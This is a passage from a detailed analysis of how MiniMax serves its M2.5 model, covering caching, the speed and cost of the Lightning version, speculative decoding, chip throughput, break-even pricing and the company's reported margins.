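From the second layer on, attention makes a token's keys and values depend on all the text before it. A change early in a request therefore invalidates the cached keys and values for everything after the change.

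Full attention made each of M2.5's tokens cost more to process in long conversations, but caching already worked well with full attention and was less reliable with Lightning Attention. In its guide for M1, MiniMax tells users to switch off the reuse of earlier input when they run one experimental mode of the serving software. The 55-step bug fix costs more than six times as much without caching, so an agent's owner could easily have lost more money from unreliable caching than they saved from cheaper attention.

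## How does M2.5-Lightning reach 100 tokens per second, and why does speed cost more?

MiniMax has not published how it serves Lightning, but it calls the two versions "identical in capability", so Lightning is probably the same model on servers tuned for speed. M2.5's design allows at least two ways to increase speed. Putting fewer users on each server makes every token more expensive to produce, and drafting several tokens at once sometimes does too.

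### The speed limit for one user

For a single user, the server reads about 9.8 GB of active weights per token, so 100 tokens per second requires about 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory. A dense model with 230 billion parameters would need 23 TB/s.

Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, reads about 4.8 TB/s from memory, so a server with four of them reads about 19 TB/s. That server couldn't run the dense model at 100 tokens per second even for one user. When the server runs M2.5, its theoretical limit for one user is almost 2,000 tokens per second.

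The KV cache lowers this limit in long conversations. With 100,000 tokens of context, one user at 100 tokens per second needs about 2.25 TB/s of memory bandwidth instead of 1 TB/s. Serving one user at that speed is still easy, but it is hard to serve enough users at that speed at once to pay for the chips.

### Why a fast token costs more to make

Each pass normally produces one token per user, so the server has to finish a pass in 10 milliseconds to give each user 100 tokens per second, compared with 20 milliseconds for 50 tokens per second.

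In 20 milliseconds, four H200s can read 384 GB. That covers all the weights, about 227 GB, plus the caches of about 155 users with 8,000 tokens of context each. In 10 milliseconds they can read only 192 GB, which isn't enough for all the weights. The batch must then be small enough to leave some experts unused, which limits it to about 36 users. Doubling each user's speed from 50 to 100 tokens per second therefore cuts the server's total output by more than half, from 7,750 tokens per second to 3,600.

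Real servers handle far fewer users, but the trade-off is similar. SemiAnalysis measures it in InferenceX, a public benchmark of AI chips, which treats M2.5 and M2.7 as one model because they share a design. The table combines those results with more H200 measurements from SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 — H200 vs MI300X*:

| Output speed per user | Users at once | Tokens per second per chip | Relative cost per token |
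|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | ~58 | 3,752 | 0.7 |
| 48 | ~25 | 2,595 | 1.0 |
| 72 | ~12 | 1,855 | 1.4 |
| 102 | ~5 | 1,011 | 2.6 |

The throughput in the third column counts both input and output tokens. Each request in this test has about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so only about a ninth of the throughput is output. The number of users fits a server with four chips, so at 102 tokens per second there is about one user per chip.

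By the formula from the previous section, five users at that speed need only about a fifth of the four chips' bandwidth, so the chips must spend much of their time on other things, such as processing new prompts and exchanging results.

How much extra a fast token costs depends on the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M2.7 on H100* reports that going from 50 to 100 tokens per second on the older H100 cut throughput per chip from 1,692 to 632, so each token cost 2.7 times as much. The increase was smaller on the GB200 NVL72, a newer Nvidia system that links 72 chips. With 4-bit weights, throughput per chip fell from 12,515 to 6,327, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M2.7 on GB200 NVL72*, so the cost per token doubled. Going from 100 to 150 tokens per second raised that cost another 3.4-fold.

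Newer chips can also increase speed without reducing throughput. Nvidia's B200 had about the same throughput at 102 tokens per second per user as the H200 had at 66. Throughput also depends on the serving setup. In a basic test by the cloud company Lambda, two B200s gave 32 users about 30 tokens per second each and handled about 4,000 tokens per second per chip. SemiAnalysis got 9,617 tokens per second per chip from B200s while giving each user a higher speed of 43.

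MiniMax charges twice as much for Lightning's output as for the standard version's. If it gets the speed from smaller batches, the price increase roughly matches the extra cost on a GB200 and is less than the extra cost on an H100 or H200. Lightning's original prices also fit this explanation, because MiniMax doubled only the output price and smaller batches mainly raise the cost of output. It's less clear why MiniMax later doubled the input price as well.

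### What Anthropic charges for speed

Anthropic launched its fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 five days before M2.5 came out. The full price was six times the standard one, but Willison (2026), in *Claude*, noted a 50% discount until the end of 16 February, so fast mode cost three times the standard price when MiniMax announced Lightning. With the discount, fast output from Opus cost $75 per million tokens, 31 times as much as Lightning's.

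| Compared with the standard version | Output speed | Input price | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5-Lightning, at launch | 2× | 1× | 2× |
| M2.5-Lightning, now | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Opus 4.6 fast mode, until 16 February | up to 2.5× | 3× | 3× |
| Opus 4.6 fast mode, after that | up to 2.5× | 6× | 6× |
| Opus 5.5 fast mode, now | up to 2.5× | 2× | 2× |

In February, MiniMax charged a much smaller premium for speed than Anthropic did, but Anthropic has since matched it. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists Opus 5.5 at $8 for input and $40 for output, twice the standard price. Anthropic no longer offers fast mode for Opus 4.6, but now offers it for Claude Fable 5.2.

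Anthropic's original sixfold price may have partly covered higher serving costs. In the InferenceX tests of MiniMax's model on B200s, a 2.4-fold increase in speed, from 43 to 102 tokens per second, raised the cost per token 4.6-fold. Opus is a different model on different servers, so these tests show only that faster output can cost much more to serve, and that a high price for it can reflect this.

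The two companies also recommend speed for different kinds of work. Anthropic aimed fast mode at people waiting for the model, for example during live debugging. It advised customers to use standard mode for long autonomous runs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. MiniMax advertised Lightning by citing the cost of running it continuously, a use that may not need the speed.

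### Speculative decoding

A server can also generate text faster by producing more than one token per pass. In speculative decoding, a small component that uses little compute drafts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them in one pass. Checking the drafted tokens is faster than generating them one by one because the model can process several known tokens at once, as it does with a prompt.

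M2.5's design includes three small draft components, which MiniMax calls multi-token-prediction modules. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* says that they draft tokens for the main model to verify in a single pass. A typical round works like this:

1. The main model has just produced a token.
2. The three modules guess the next three tokens, one after another.
3. The main model processes its own last token and the three guesses in one pass, which shows what it would have written at each position.
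4. The software accepts the guesses up to the first one that the main model rejects. It replaces that one with the main model's choice and discards the rest.

Suppose the model has written "The capital of France" and the modules guess "is", "Paris" and "and". If the main model would also choose the first two but would put a comma after "Paris", the software keeps "is Paris" and adds the comma, so the pass produces three tokens instead of one. If all three guesses are right, the pass produces four, because the main model also supplies the token that follows them. If the first guess is wrong, the pass still produces one.

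Speculative decoding doesn't lower the quality of the output, because the main model checks every guessed token. When the model picks its words partly at random, the rule for accepting guesses preserves the original probabilities. Speculative decoding is therefore compatible with MiniMax's statement that both versions are equally capable.

If each guess has a probability *a* of being right, given that the earlier ones were, a pass produces this many tokens on average:

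1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³

| Acceptance rate (*a*) | Tokens per pass | Output speed at 50 passes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.62 | 81 |
| 60% | 2.18 | 109 |
| 80% | 2.95 | 148 |
| 90% | 3.44 | 172 |

An acceptance rate of about 54% would double the speed from 50 to 100 tokens per second, if the extra work didn't slow the passes down. MiniMax hasn't published M2.5's acceptance rate or said whether the standard version also uses the modules.

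### When drafting pays off

In a mixture of experts, the extra work does slow the passes down. Each guess goes through its own eight experts, so the server has to read more weights to check four tokens than to generate one. The table uses the previous section's formula, which assumes even routing, and an acceptance rate of 80%:

| Users | Weights read per pass, no drafts | Weights read per pass, three drafts | Weights read per token, no drafts | Weights read per token, three drafts |
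|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 GB | 30 GB | 9.8 GB | 10.0 GB |
| 32 | 146 GB | 224 GB | 4.6 GB | 2.4 GB |
| 64 | 198 GB | 227 GB | 3.1 GB | 1.2 GB |

For a single user, drafting doesn't reduce the amount of weights the server reads. With 64 users, the server reads nearly all the experts anyway, so the guesses add little extra reading. At several thousand tokens per pass, arithmetic limits the speed, and wrong guesses waste computation.

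Drafting does speed up output for single users in practice, probably because reading weights takes up only a small part of each pass when a server has so few users. In *2x Faster on a 229B MoE* (2026), the software consultancy Thoughtworks reports that it more than doubled M2.5's speed for one user on H200s with a draft component it trained itself. The best drafting method depended on the batch size.

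Hugging Face's *MiniMax M2.5 DFlash* describes a different draft model that proposes a block of tokens at once. It averaged 3.9 to 4.5 tokens per pass on mathematics, programming and conversation tests. A single user received 331 to 385 tokens per second. With 32 users, each received about 130 to 146, still above Lightning's 100.

Speculative decoding can also slow a server down. In a test on Huawei's Ascend chips with 32 simultaneous requests, it reduced total output from 631 tokens per second to 377, according to *MiniMax-M2.5 (W8A8)*, a deployment guide from the Chinese software company Alauda. The main model accepted only about 44% of first guesses. At that rate, three guesses would yield about 1.7 tokens per pass, but the server would read about 1.5 times as many weights, leaving almost no gain to offset the time spent drafting. Alauda recommends running M2.5 without speculative decoding.

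When vLLM (2026) tested several drafting methods on AMD chips, the effect on throughput also varied with the model, the draft component, the type of work and the number of guesses.

If it works well, speculative decoding can lower costs instead of raising speed. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 428B · Speculative Decoding* compares MiniMax's later M3 with and without speculative decoding on H200s. With output speed held at 41 tokens per second, speculative decoding increased throughput per chip by 77%. SemiAnalysis reports a 97% increase on B200s at 59 tokens per second. If MiniMax gets similar results with M2.5, a Lightning token may cost it much less than the batch-size measurements suggest.

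Outsiders can't easily check this, because MiniMax seems to have left the draft modules out of the download. The published settings list three of these modules, but the main model's weights and their scaling factors account for all 228,703,644,928 parameters that SemiAnalysis counts in the files. This would explain why Thoughtworks had to train its own component, and why SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Speculative Decoding* has no results for M2.5 with the model's own draft modules.

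### How MiniMax trained the draft modules

MiniMax began with a single module, which it trained together with the main model. In a small experiment, learning to predict an extra token also seemed to improve the model slightly. Its score rose from 19.6 to 21.3 in mathematics and from 14.1 to 15.0 in reasoning, while general knowledge stayed about the same.

Late in training, MiniMax expanded the one module to three. It copied weights from the main model into them, because modules that started from random values learned more slowly and temporarily made the main model worse. It first trained the modules alone and then together with the main model. Keeping the main model frozen throughout led to worse drafts.

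Reinforcement learning changes the main model's behaviour, so modules trained on the old behaviour make more wrong predictions. According to *Forge*, MiniMax's description of its training system, the company kept updating the modules during this stage so that their predictions continued to match the model. It used them to speed up the enormous number of practice attempts that the training required. MiniMax therefore had speculative decoding working for M2.5 on its own machines, so Lightning plausibly uses it too, though this is unconfirmed.

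### Separate machines for input and output

New prompts can interrupt the output of everyone else on the server. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 280 trillion operations to process, including attention. Four H200s could do this in about 70 milliseconds if they reached half their theoretical speed. A Lightning user should receive seven tokens in that time, but receives none if the server processes the whole prompt at once.

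Splitting the prompt into pieces, as described in the previous section, avoids this gap but makes many passes a little slower. A provider that promises a steady 100 tokens per second may prefer to use two separate groups of machines. The first processes the prompt and sends the KV cache to the second, which generates the output. For 10,000 tokens, the cache is about 1.3 GB at 8 bits per value.

Each group can then use the arrangement of chips that suits its job. But each group needs a full copy of the weights, so the method makes sense only for a provider with a lot of traffic. MiniMax used it in M2.5's training runs, where it found that mixing the two jobs caused particular trouble for mixture-of-experts models. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading labs use separate machines in their commercial services. MiniMax may well do the same for Lightning.

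### Measured speeds

The standard version runs at about the speed MiniMax promised. DeepInfra's *MiniMax-M2.5 API Benchmarks* (2026) compared companies that were selling access to M2.5 in early April, using prompts of 10,000 tokens and taking the median over three days:

| Provider | Output speed (tokens per second) | Wait for the first token | Time for a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, standard version | 49 | 3.2 s | ~54 s |
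| DeepInfra | 66 | 0.6 s | 39 s |
| SiliconFlow | 85 | 1.9 s | 31 s |
| Together AI (4-bit weights) | 95 | 0.4 s | 27 s |
| Clarifai | 143 | 0.5 s | 18 s |
| Fireworks | 193 | 0.8 s | 14 s |
| SambaNova | 395 | 1.6 s | 8 s |

DeepInfra sells M2.5 and recommends its own service, but its figures show most competitors as faster, so it probably didn't skew them much in its own favour. The times in the last column imply about 2,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer, and the figure for MiniMax is based on the same assumption. Lightning would take about 28 seconds with the same wait for the first token.

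Opus 4.6 is usually quoted at about 52 tokens per second in its normal mode. The standard version of M2.5 was therefore no faster than Opus, and the claim of roughly double the speed could apply only to Lightning. Three other companies served the same weights faster than Lightning did. MiniMax and these providers had chosen different trade-offs between speed and cost.

SambaNova's lead comes partly from its chips, which it designs itself. In a later test of M2.7 on its SN50 chips, SambaNova reports about 800 tokens per second in a setup tuned for speed and about 400 in one tuned for throughput. At 400 tokens per second, throughput approached the best that B200 systems achieved with the same model. Different chips can therefore greatly improve the trade-off between speed and throughput, but they don't remove it.

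There is little outside evidence about Lightning. One customer, Cereal, wrote a benchmark tool and found that Lightning "consistently maintained around 100tps". Cereal reported this in *MiniMax-M2.7-highspeed is no longer maintaining 100tps*, a complaint that the fast version of the next model managed only 75 to 80 tokens per second. The result for Lightning is more credible because the same tool detected a shortfall in the later model, but it is still one person's test.

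A better measurement may never appear. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M2.5 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* now covers four providers of M2.5, not including MiniMax. Vercel's *MiniMax M2.5 High Speed*, a reseller's page for Lightning, gave 18 November 2026 as the date the model would stop being available.

### Did the speed shorten the work?

On SWE-Bench Verified, M2.5 took an average of 22.8 minutes per task, compared with 31.3 for M2.1 and 22.9 for Opus 4.6. MiniMax called the gain over M2.1 a 37% speed improvement, which is correct if it means tasks per hour; the time per task fell by 27%.

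MiniMax didn't say which version of M2.5 it tested or how fast Opus was running. If it tested Lightning, M2.5 took as long as Opus despite writing about twice as fast. M2.5 may have written more, since it used 79% more tokens per problem than Opus on SWE-rebench, though most of those tokens were input.

The improvement over M2.1 also can't have come mainly from using fewer tokens, since their number fell by only 5%. MiniMax gives part of the credit to parallel tool calls, in which the model asks for several things at once. Suppose an agent needs to run four commands. Each request takes 3 seconds before the first token appears, each command takes 4 seconds to run, and writing one takes 1 second on Lightning or 2 on the standard version:

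| Time to run four commands | Standard version | Lightning |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 36 s | 32 s |
| All at once | 15 s | 11 s |

In this made-up case, parallel calls save 21 seconds, while doubling the output speed saves only 4. Parallel calls also lower the bill, because the agent's software resends the history once instead of four times. They work only if no command depends on another's result.

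MiniMax trained M2.5 to look for such savings. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model only for getting the right result, so the model has no reason to prefer a quick solution to a slow one. MiniMax added a reward based on this ratio:

time taken / reference time

The reward rises as the ratio falls. The time includes waiting for tools and any helper agents, so the model can increase its reward by running tasks in parallel or by writing less. MiniMax adds this reward to two others, one for the result and one for good behaviour along the way, such as formatting tool requests correctly. The reward for the result matters because a model trained on time alone would learn to give up immediately.

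MiniMax hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without the time reward, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from that reward. On several search tests, M2.5 also got better results than M2.1 with about 20% fewer rounds. Faster servers could also explain part of the drop in task times, because MiniMax doesn't say whether it ran M2.1 and M2.5 at the same output speed.

How much time Lightning saves depends on how much of a task the model spends writing. If a 22.8-minute task on Lightning is half writing and half waiting for tools, the standard version takes 34.2 minutes, rather than the 45.6 it would take if the whole task were writing. At current prices and with 90% of the input cached, Lightning then costs about 19 cents more and saves 11.4 minutes, or roughly $1 for every hour saved. That is worth paying when a programmer is waiting for the result, but not for a job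 that runs overnight.

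## Does the price cover the cost of serving the model?

MiniMax's list price for M2.5 probably covers the cost of running the model, easily on new chips and narrowly on older ones. It is far too low to cover the company's research as well. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax spent $297 million on research and development, but its gross profit, which is what remained from all its sales after the direct cost of providing its services, was $20.8 million.

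### The break-even point

A server's income depends on how many tokens it processes, while its cost depends mostly on how many hours it runs. Comparing the two requires a fixed type of request. SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark uses requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At M2.5's list price, one of these brings in:

8,000 × $0.30/million + 1,000 × $1.20/million = $0.0036

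That is an average of $0.40 per million tokens. A chip that costs $2 an hour has to process 5 million tokens an hour, or about 1,390 per second, to break even. Each extra dollar of hourly cost raises that rate by about 690 tokens per second.

The table compares this income with SemiAnalysis' measurements at about 50 tokens per second per user, the speed of the standard version. The comparison assumes the chip is busy for the whole hour.

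| Chip | Tokens per second per chip | Income per hour | Hourly cost, owned | Hourly cost, retail rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,692 | $2.44 | $1.17 | $1.78 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,035 | $2.93 | $1.10 | $1.60 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2,595 | $3.74 | $1.22 | not given |
| AMD MI355X, 4-bit weights | 7,692 | $11.08 | $1.50 | $2.10 |
| Nvidia B200 | 9,617 | $13.85 | $1.73 | not given |
| Nvidia B300, 4-bit weights | 12,253 | $17.64 | $2.26 | $3.00 |
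| Nvidia GB200 NVL72, 4-bit weights | 12,515 | $18.02 | $1.86 | $2.60 |

The AMD figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M2.7 on MI325X* and *Running MiniMax M2.7 on MI355X*, and the B300 figures from its *Running MiniMax M2.7 on B300*. The lower of the two hourly costs is what a very large cloud company pays to own the chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar*. The H200 result is for 48 tokens per second per user and the B200 result for 43.

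Every chip in the table exceeds the 1,390-token threshold, but the H100 does so by only a small margin. After rent at retail rates, 27% of the income would remain with an H100 and 86% with a GB200.

The results for the newest chips may be somewhat too favorable. Tests of three of them used 4-bit weights, which take half the memory of the 8-bit weights MiniMax published and may make the model slightly worse. The B200 test used 8-bit weights, though, and the chip still earned several times its cost. For some setups with separate machines for input and output, SemiAnalysis divides the throughput by the number of chips in only one of the two groups. The GB200 tests include setups with separate machines, so that chip's real throughput could be lower.

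### Which chips and what rent?

MiniMax hasn't said which chips it used for M2.5. It rents computing power from other companies, according to *Financial Information*, a chapter of its draft prospectus. The cost of owning chips is therefore lower than what MiniMax pays, and the retail rental price is probably a better guide.

The older chips may also be more relevant. MiniMax measured the speed of M3's new attention method on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In August, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, told investors that the company was adapting M3 to Chinese chips and would soon have a large cluster of them, according to Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). If MiniMax served M2.5 mainly on chips like the H100, its margin was thin.

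The margin may have been even thinner in February, because serving software improves quickly and SemiAnalysis ran its tests between late March and June. Yan said in August that the throughput of MiniMax's text models per unit of computing power had risen threefold in a little over two months, according to Huxiu's *MiniMax半年营收增长283.1%，收入结构从C端转向B端，开放平台成主力* (2026). If an H100 had been a third slower in February than in SemiAnalysis' test, it would have earned $1.62 an hour, less than the retail rent.

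Companies that rent chips by the hour without a long contract pay far more. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) gives average on-demand prices from July 2026 of $7.80 an hour for a B200 and $4.71 for an MI355X. At SemiAnalysis' throughput, renting either chip would still be profitable if it were busy enough. But Lambda's basic test setup of two B200s handling 32 simultaneous requests processed 8,062 tokens per second in total. That would earn $11.61 an hour at M2.5's list price, while the two chips would cost $15.60. A company that rents two chips for its own staff could therefore easily pay more than MiniMax charges.

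Idle time raises the cost per token, because the provider pays rent whether or not the GPU is busy. At the retail rent, an H100 has to be busy 73% of the time to break even, an MI325X 55% and a B300 17%. An H100 that is busy half of the time costs $0.58 per million tokens processed and earns $0.40.

### Did Lightning cover its cost?

M2.5-Lightning was riskier than the standard version at its launch price. MiniMax had doubled the price of output but not of input, so the benchmark request brought in $0.53 per million tokens, only a third more than on the standard version. SemiAnalysis estimates that serving the model at Lightning's speed on an H100 costs $0.51 per million tokens for a company that owns the chips. At retail rental prices, it would cost $0.78.

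MiniMax later doubled the input price as well, which raised the income to $0.80. That is just above the cost on a rented H100, so the increase may have corrected a price that was too low. The calculation doesn't include speculative decoding, which could have made Lightning much cheaper to run.

### Caching lowers income more than cost

SemiAnalysis' test consists of single exchanges, with no earlier conversation to reuse. But an agent's requests are mostly cached input, which MiniMax sells at a tenth of the normal price. On SWE-rebench, M2.5 cost $0.13 for 2.33 million tokens, or less than 6 cents per million. The provider also does much less work for cached tokens, so its margin depends on whether its cost falls as much as its income.

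The table gives a rough calculation for the tenth step of the bug fix from the first section, in which the agent resends 26,000 tokens, adds 2,000 new ones and gets 500 tokens of output. The calculation assumes an H200 that reads 4.8 TB of memory per second, performs 1,000 trillion operations per second and serves batches of 64 users. It includes only arithmetic for input and only memory reads for output.

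| Request | Income | Chip time | Income per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: 8,000 new tokens, 1,000 output | 0.36 cents | 1.08 s | $12.00 |
| Agent step without caching | 0.90 cents | 1.84 s | $17.60 |
| Agent step with caching | 0.20 cents | 0.81 s | $8.80 |

Caching lowers the income from the agent's request by 78% but the chip time by only 56%, because writing the output takes as long as before. A chip serving well-cached agents therefore earns about a quarter less per hour than one serving the benchmark requests, and half as much as one serving the same agents without caching. Caching also requires storing the earlier text between requests, which isn't included in the table.

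The dollar amounts in the last column are far too high. SemiAnalysis' measurements imply that an H200 brings in about $3.74 an hour serving the benchmark requests. If real servers fall short of the ideal by the same proportion when serving agents, well-cached agents would bring in about $2.70 an hour. The chip would then have to be busy about three quarters of the time to cover a rent of $2 an hour.

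MiniMax's main customers for M2.5 were thus among its least profitable per hour of chip time. With M2.7, it raised the price of cached input from $0.03 to $0.06. At that price, MiniMax would earn as much per chip-hour from the same agent step as from the benchmark request. It hasn't explained the increase, but it may have found that $0.03 was too little.

### What other companies charged

Other companies' prices offer a check that doesn't depend on guesses about MiniMax's chips. Since the weights are public, any company can run M2.5 and set its own price. In April 2026, DeepInfra charged less than MiniMax for both input and output, and so did SiliconFlow:

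| Seller | New input | Output | Average for the benchmark request | Break-even throughput at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.40 | 1,390 |
| DeepInfra | $0.27 | $0.95 | $0.35 | 1,610 |
| SiliconFlow | $0.20 | $1.00 | $0.29 | 1,920 |

Together AI, Fireworks, Clarifai and SambaNova charged about the same as MiniMax. DeepInfra lists their blended price as $0.53, the same as MiniMax's. (Another table on the same page gives them an input price of $0.50 and an output price of $0.55, but this contradicts MiniMax's own price list.)

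These companies didn't pay to train M2.5, so they had no research costs to recover. They also had no reason to subsidise MiniMax's model in particular, and could have chosen not to offer it if it lost money. Six of them sell it at or below the original price, so serving it probably doesn't cost much more than that.

But a host may sell below cost to attract customers who might later buy other models, and it may have investors who will cover the loss. DeepInfra, for example, announced a $107 million funding round. A host with idle chips also gains from any price that covers the extra electricity, even if that price wouldn't pay for the chips in the long run. Some hosts also use chips unlike any that MiniMax is known to use.

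SiliconFlow's offer is the hardest to explain on older hardware. It charged a third less than MiniMax for M2.5's input tokens and delivered 85 tokens per second. Serving the benchmark request on an H100 at only 75 tokens per second costs $0.30 per million tokens, even for a company that owns the chip. That is slightly more than SiliconFlow charged. SiliconFlow must have had newer chips or better software than SemiAnalysis tested, or it was losing money on requests like these.

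The discounts may not have lasted. The four hosts that Artificial Analysis now tracks don't include DeepInfra or SiliconFlow, and the cheapest three all charge MiniMax's list price. M2.5 is now an old model with fewer sellers, so the return to the list price doesn't show that the lower prices were unprofitable.

MiniMax has limited this kind of competition for M2.7. The model's stricter licence requires commercial users to get MiniMax's permission and, according to SemiAnalysis, to display the words "Built with MiniMax M2.7". MiniMax can refuse a host that wants to undercut it, or ask for a share of the revenue. Other hosts' prices for M2.7 may include such a payment, so they are weaker evidence of the cost of serving the model.

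When investors asked in August whether open weights hurt MiniMax's business, Yan said a model's long-run pricing power depends on its performance, cost, stability and pace of improvement, not on whether it is open. M2.7 has a stricter licence, which suggests that MiniMax wasn't willing to rely on those advantages alone for that model.

### What MiniMax's accounts show

MiniMax is a listed company, so it has to publish its revenue and costs. Its cost of sales is a good measure of what it spends on serving its models. In the first nine months of 2025, 92.7% of that cost was for renting computers to answer users' requests, and most of the rest was commissions to app stores and similar platforms. MiniMax counts the computers it rents for training as research and development.

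The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and those for the first halves of 2025 and 2026 come from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus those for the first half.

| US dollars, millions | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin | Research and development | Adjusted loss |
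|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30.5 | 3.7 | 12.2% | 189.0 | 244.2 |
| 2025 | 79.0 | 20.1 | 25.4% | 252.8 | 250.9 |
| First half of 2025 | 30.4 | 3.7 | 12.1% | 124.3 | 138.7 |
| Second half of 2025 | 48.6 | 16.4 | 33.7% | 128.4 | 112.1 |
| First half of 2026 | 116.6 | 20.8 | 17.9% | 296.9 | 293.0 |

The adjusted loss leaves out share-based staff pay, the cost of going public and changes in the value of some financial liabilities. Those changes came to $1.59 billion in 2025, when MiniMax's rising valuation increased the recorded value of its preferred shares.

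MiniMax's gross margin has been positive in every period since 2024, so its customers as a group pay more than it costs to serve them. The company reports that the margin rose from 12.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026, and attributes the increase to "improving infrastructure efficiency". Compared with the second half of 2025, however, the margin fell by almost half.

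Huxiu's *MiniMax市值五个月蒸发76%* (2026) uses the less flattering comparison. Its columnist, Huang Qingchun, blames cheap subscriptions and a price war among Chinese AI companies. This explanation fits the figures better than MiniMax's. Revenue was $68 million higher than in the previous half-year, but gross profit rose by only $4.4 million, so MiniMax kept less than 7 cents of each additional dollar as gross profit. Better infrastructure alone can't produce this result, though it may have kept gross profit from being even lower.

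### How much does the API business earn?

The company-wide margin covers very different products. MiniMax also runs video, audio and chat apps for consumers, most of whom pay nothing. In the first nine months of 2025 its apps had an average of 27.6 million monthly users, and about 1.8 million people paid for them. MiniMax's draft prospectus gives the margin for each side of the business:

| First nine months of 2025 | Revenue | Cost of sales | Gross margin |
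|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps ("AI-native products") | $38.0 million | $36.2 million | 4.7% |
| API and other business services ("Open Platform") | $15.4 million | $4.7 million | 69.4% |

A margin of 69.4% would mean that serving a request cost less than a third of what the customer paid. But these nine months ended before MiniMax released M2, its first model at $0.30 and $1.20, so we can't tell from them whether those prices are profitable. The business side also sold access to video and speech models, and it licensed models to companies that ran them on their own machines, so MiniMax spent almost nothing on serving those companies.

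The results for the first half of 2026 don't give separate margins, but they limit what the API margin can have been. The business side had grown to $73.9 million of revenue and the consumer apps to $42.6 million, and together they made $20.8 million of gross profit. Each assumption about the apps implies a margin for the API business:

| If the consumer apps' margin was | the API business' margin was |
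|---|---|
| −71% | 69% |
| 0% | 28% |
| 4.7%, as in 2025 | 25% |
| 20% | 17% |

The API business could have kept its old margin only if the apps had suddenly become very unprofitable. Its margin much more likely fell from about 69% to around 25%. During this period, M2.5 and then M2.7 brought MiniMax most of its new business customers. Average daily use of the M2 models was already six times as high in February as in December.

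A margin of about 25% is close to the 27% that the H100 calculation gave for the list price, but this is partly a coincidence, because many customers don't pay the list price. MiniMax lists the "rapid adoption" of its Token Plan, the subscription for developers, among the reasons its revenue grew. The $10 subscription could give a very heavy user tokens worth about $127 at list prices, as calculated in an earlier section. If serving costs half of the list price, MiniMax loses money on any subscriber who uses more than about 16% of that allowance.

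Sales at the list price could therefore be quite profitable while the subscriptions lose money, or both could earn a little. MiniMax doesn't publish the split between them. Huxiu's columnist estimates that about 80% of the Token Plan's revenue comes from business users, who have more reason than hobbyists to use everything they pay for.

Yan expects the margin to improve again. His target for M3.1 was to cut serving costs to about a third of their level when M3 came out. MiniMax would pass part of the saving on to customers and keep the rest, so he saw no contradiction between lower prices and a higher margin. Both are possible if costs fall faster than prices, but competitors' costs are falling too, and customers can switch models easily.

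### Covering the research as well

A positive gross margin means that MiniMax doesn't lose money each time it answers a request. For the company to be profitable overall, its gross profit must also cover the cost of the research that produces its models. Gross profit covered only 8% of research and development spending in 2025 and 7% in the first half of 2026.

Growth alone won't close this gap soon. At the half-year's rate, research and development costs about $594 million a year. With a gross margin of 17.9%, MiniMax would need about $3.3 billion of annual revenue to cover that, before any spending on sales and administration. In August, Yan said that annualised revenue had passed $800 million. According to Huxiu, MiniMax calculated this by multiplying one week's revenue by 52, so an unusually good week could inflate it. Even if the figure is right, MiniMax would need a gross margin of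 74% at that revenue to cover its research and development.

M2.5's price probably pays for the chips that serve it but contributes little to the cost of developing the next model. Investors cover the rest for now. MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash and financial assets at the end of June and raised about $2 billion more in July. At the first half's rate of loss, that money would last more than five years, so the company doesn't have to raise its prices soon.

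In its annual report, MiniMax also repeated the claim that four agents can run for a year on $10,000. It based this figure on Lightning's price of $1 an hour, but the figure is roughly right only for the standard version.

### What might be in a Western price?

One explanation for the gap is that American companies, whose prices also have to cover serving costs and contribute to research, keep a bigger share of each dollar. At February's list prices, the benchmark request cost $7.22 per million tokens on Claude Opus 4.6 and $3.11 on GPT-5.2, compared with $0.40 on M2.5. The table shows what serving these models would cost if the companies earned various hypothetical gross margins, to test how much of the gap this explanation can account for.

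| Assumed gross margin | Serving cost, Opus 4.6 | Multiple of M2.5's price | Serving cost, GPT-5.2 | Multiple of M2.5's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $4.33 | 10.8 | $1.87 | 4.7 |
| 60% | $2.89 | 7.2 | $1.24 | 3.1 |
| 80% | $1.44 | 3.6 | $0.62 | 1.6 |

Even if Anthropic's margin on Opus were 80%, serving it would cost several times what MiniMax charges for M2.5. Opus costs more to serve than M2.5 unless that margin is at least 94%. For GPT-5.2, the threshold is 87%.

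Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may be larger, with more active parameters per token, but the companies don't publish their sizes. Outsiders therefore can't do the same calculation for Opus that they can do for M2.5, whose weights are published. The companies may also use different chips, or keep more spare capacity so that customers rarely have to wait.

A company-wide gross margin wouldn't answer the question either, because it averages across different businesses. MiniMax reported a gross margin of 23.3% for the first nine months of 2025, which combined 4.7% on one side of its business with 69.4% on the other. An American company's margin similarly combines API sales with subscriptions and, in some cases, the cost of serving free users.

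A price cut is not reliable evidence of a lower serving cost. When Anthropic lowered the price of its top model by two thirds with Opus 4.5, it may have accepted a smaller margin, or the new model may have been cheaper to serve.

### Cheaper development

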